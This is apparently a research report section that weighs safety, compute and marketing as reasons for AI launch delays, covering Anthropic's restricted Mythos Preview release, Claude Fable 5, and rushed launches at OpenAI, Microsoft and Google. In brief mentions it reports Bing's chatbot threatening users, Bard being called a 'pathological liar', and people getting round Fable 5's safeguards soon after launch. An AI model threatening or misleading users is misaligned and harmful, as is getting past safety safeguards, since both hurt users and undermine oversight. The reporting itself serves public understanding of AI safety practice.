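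Anthropic gave access to the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million of free use so that they could find and repair flaws. It made wider release of models of this class conditional on progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous model.

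Claude Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, went on general sale on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement and 15 weeks after internal use of Mythos Preview began. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had tested the model internally and with outside attackers, and had risky requests passed to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026), Dianne Na Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". In early data, at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, though Penn accepted that the safeguards would block some harmless requests.

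Anthropic kept using Mythos Preview itself during the delay. A risk report by the company describes the model as "used heavily within Anthropic" for coding, generating data and other tasks. The delay protected the public from criminals who might use the model, while Anthropic's own research continued to benefit from it. The delay was also voluntary. *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's statement that the decision was not made because of requirements in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

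Scarce computing capacity could also explain the delay. Analytics Insight's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* says OpenAI reportedly told investors that Anthropic lacked the capacity for a wider launch. The article concludes that such limits may have played a part but that safety shaped the final decision. Prices give OpenAI's claim some support. Mythos Preview cost its partners $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5. If Mythos Preview, the older model, was also more expensive to run, Anthropic might have struggled to serve it to everyone. But OpenAI competes with Anthropic, and a high price may also reflect what customers will pay.

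Altman's own explanation was marketing. An announcement that a model is too dangerous to sell does attract attention, and Anthropic had financial reasons to want attention that spring. Nolan reports that the company confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before it launched Fable 5. The listing might help explain why the delay ended when it did, but not why it began.

Several outsiders thought the caution was justified. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) titled his piece *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, contrasts the case with GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld out of a general fear of what it might do. The danger from Mythos Preview was specific, and the owners of the affected software could confirm the flaws and repair them.

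Rivals had not caught up by June. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* found that Fable 5 made OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "feel small and dumb", and accepted that the cautious roll-out was justified. Anthropic therefore had the kind of lead that lets a firm delay its launch in most of the models in this report. OpenAI expanded its restricted programme for cybersecurity, but no rival launched a comparable model for general use that would have forced Anthropic to choose between safety and its lead.

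The nine-week delay did not make the safeguards secure. Stratechery writes that people apparently found a way around them shortly after the launch, and the government forced the model off the market three days after the launch. The delay may have been more useful in giving defenders time to prepare. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says security staff had been preparing since April.

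Some of Fable 5's restrictions also served commercial purposes. They covered attempts at distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on another model's answers. They also weakened the model's help with machine-learning research, which Anthropic disclosed to users only after angry complaints. Limiting help with AI research could slow dangerous progress elsewhere, but it could also slow competitors.

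### Launches that companies hurried

The clearest evidence of shortened testing comes from journalists' sources inside and around the companies. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. It had presented the model one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that it chose the date with Google in mind, though companies in many industries time announcements this way.

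In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine its new models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That may be true, since automated tests can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But running known tests faster won't reveal in a week a danger that takes people two months to discover.

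In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some users of its Bing search engine in India before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved the test. The New York Times reported this in 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it. When Microsoft launched the new Bing more widely in February 2023, the chatbot threatened some users and declared its love for one. Within days, the company limited each conversation to five questions.

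Google faced similar pressure after ChatGPT's success. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that employees who tried Bard before its launch had called it a "pathological liar", and that a manager had overruled a team that judged it not ready. Google described Bard as an experiment and released it gradually.

These cases fit the prediction that firms launch sooner when a rival is close, but journalists are more likely to hear about a rushed launch than a routine one. The harm that followed was also minor, and none of these systems was an AGI. The cases do show that competitive deadlines can override a company's own safety procedures. The GPT-4 case makes it especially hard to sort companies into careful and careless ones, because OpenAI spent months testing the same model that its partner tried out on the public early.

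### Telling a safety delay from another kind

Companies usually have several reasons for choosing a launch date, so a statement that mentions safety is weak evidence that safety concerns delayed the launch. A more useful question is whether the company would have launched sooner without those concerns.

It helps if the company sets a measurable condition in advance. OpenAI compared its open-weight model with a danger level already defined in its policy. Anthropic's condition for models like Mythos Preview included no figure, such as the largest share of dangerous hacking requests that the safeguards could let through, so only Anthropic could judge when it had made enough progress.

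A company's choice of early customers can also indicate why it is limiting access. A company that is short of chips can raise its price or keep a waiting list, and let more people in as capacity grows. One that fears misuse should select customers by what they will do with the model, even if others offer to pay more. Anthropic chose organisations that look after important software, which suggests that safety was a reason. But they included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also supply Anthropic with computing capacity, so their early access could have had commercial reasons too.

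How a company uses a model it has withheld shows which danger it had in mind. Heavy internal use is consistent with a fear that criminals would misuse the model. A company that fears the model itself should also restrict its own use or slow training, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face hack.

A delay is more convincing evidence that a firm cares about safety when the firm loses revenue by it. OpenAI lost no sales by holding back GPT-2, whereas Anthropic may have given up a large market by holding back the first Claude. But lost revenue alone proves little, because a firm also loses revenue when a shortage of chips delays its launch.

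Most of the remaining doubt concerns facts that companies have but rarely publish: the original launch date, the forecast of available chips and the results of each round of tests. An outside evaluator with access to those records could compare them to see whether safety explained a delay. It would if there were enough chips to launch in April and the safeguards kept failing until June, but not if the safeguards passed in April and the chips arrived in June.
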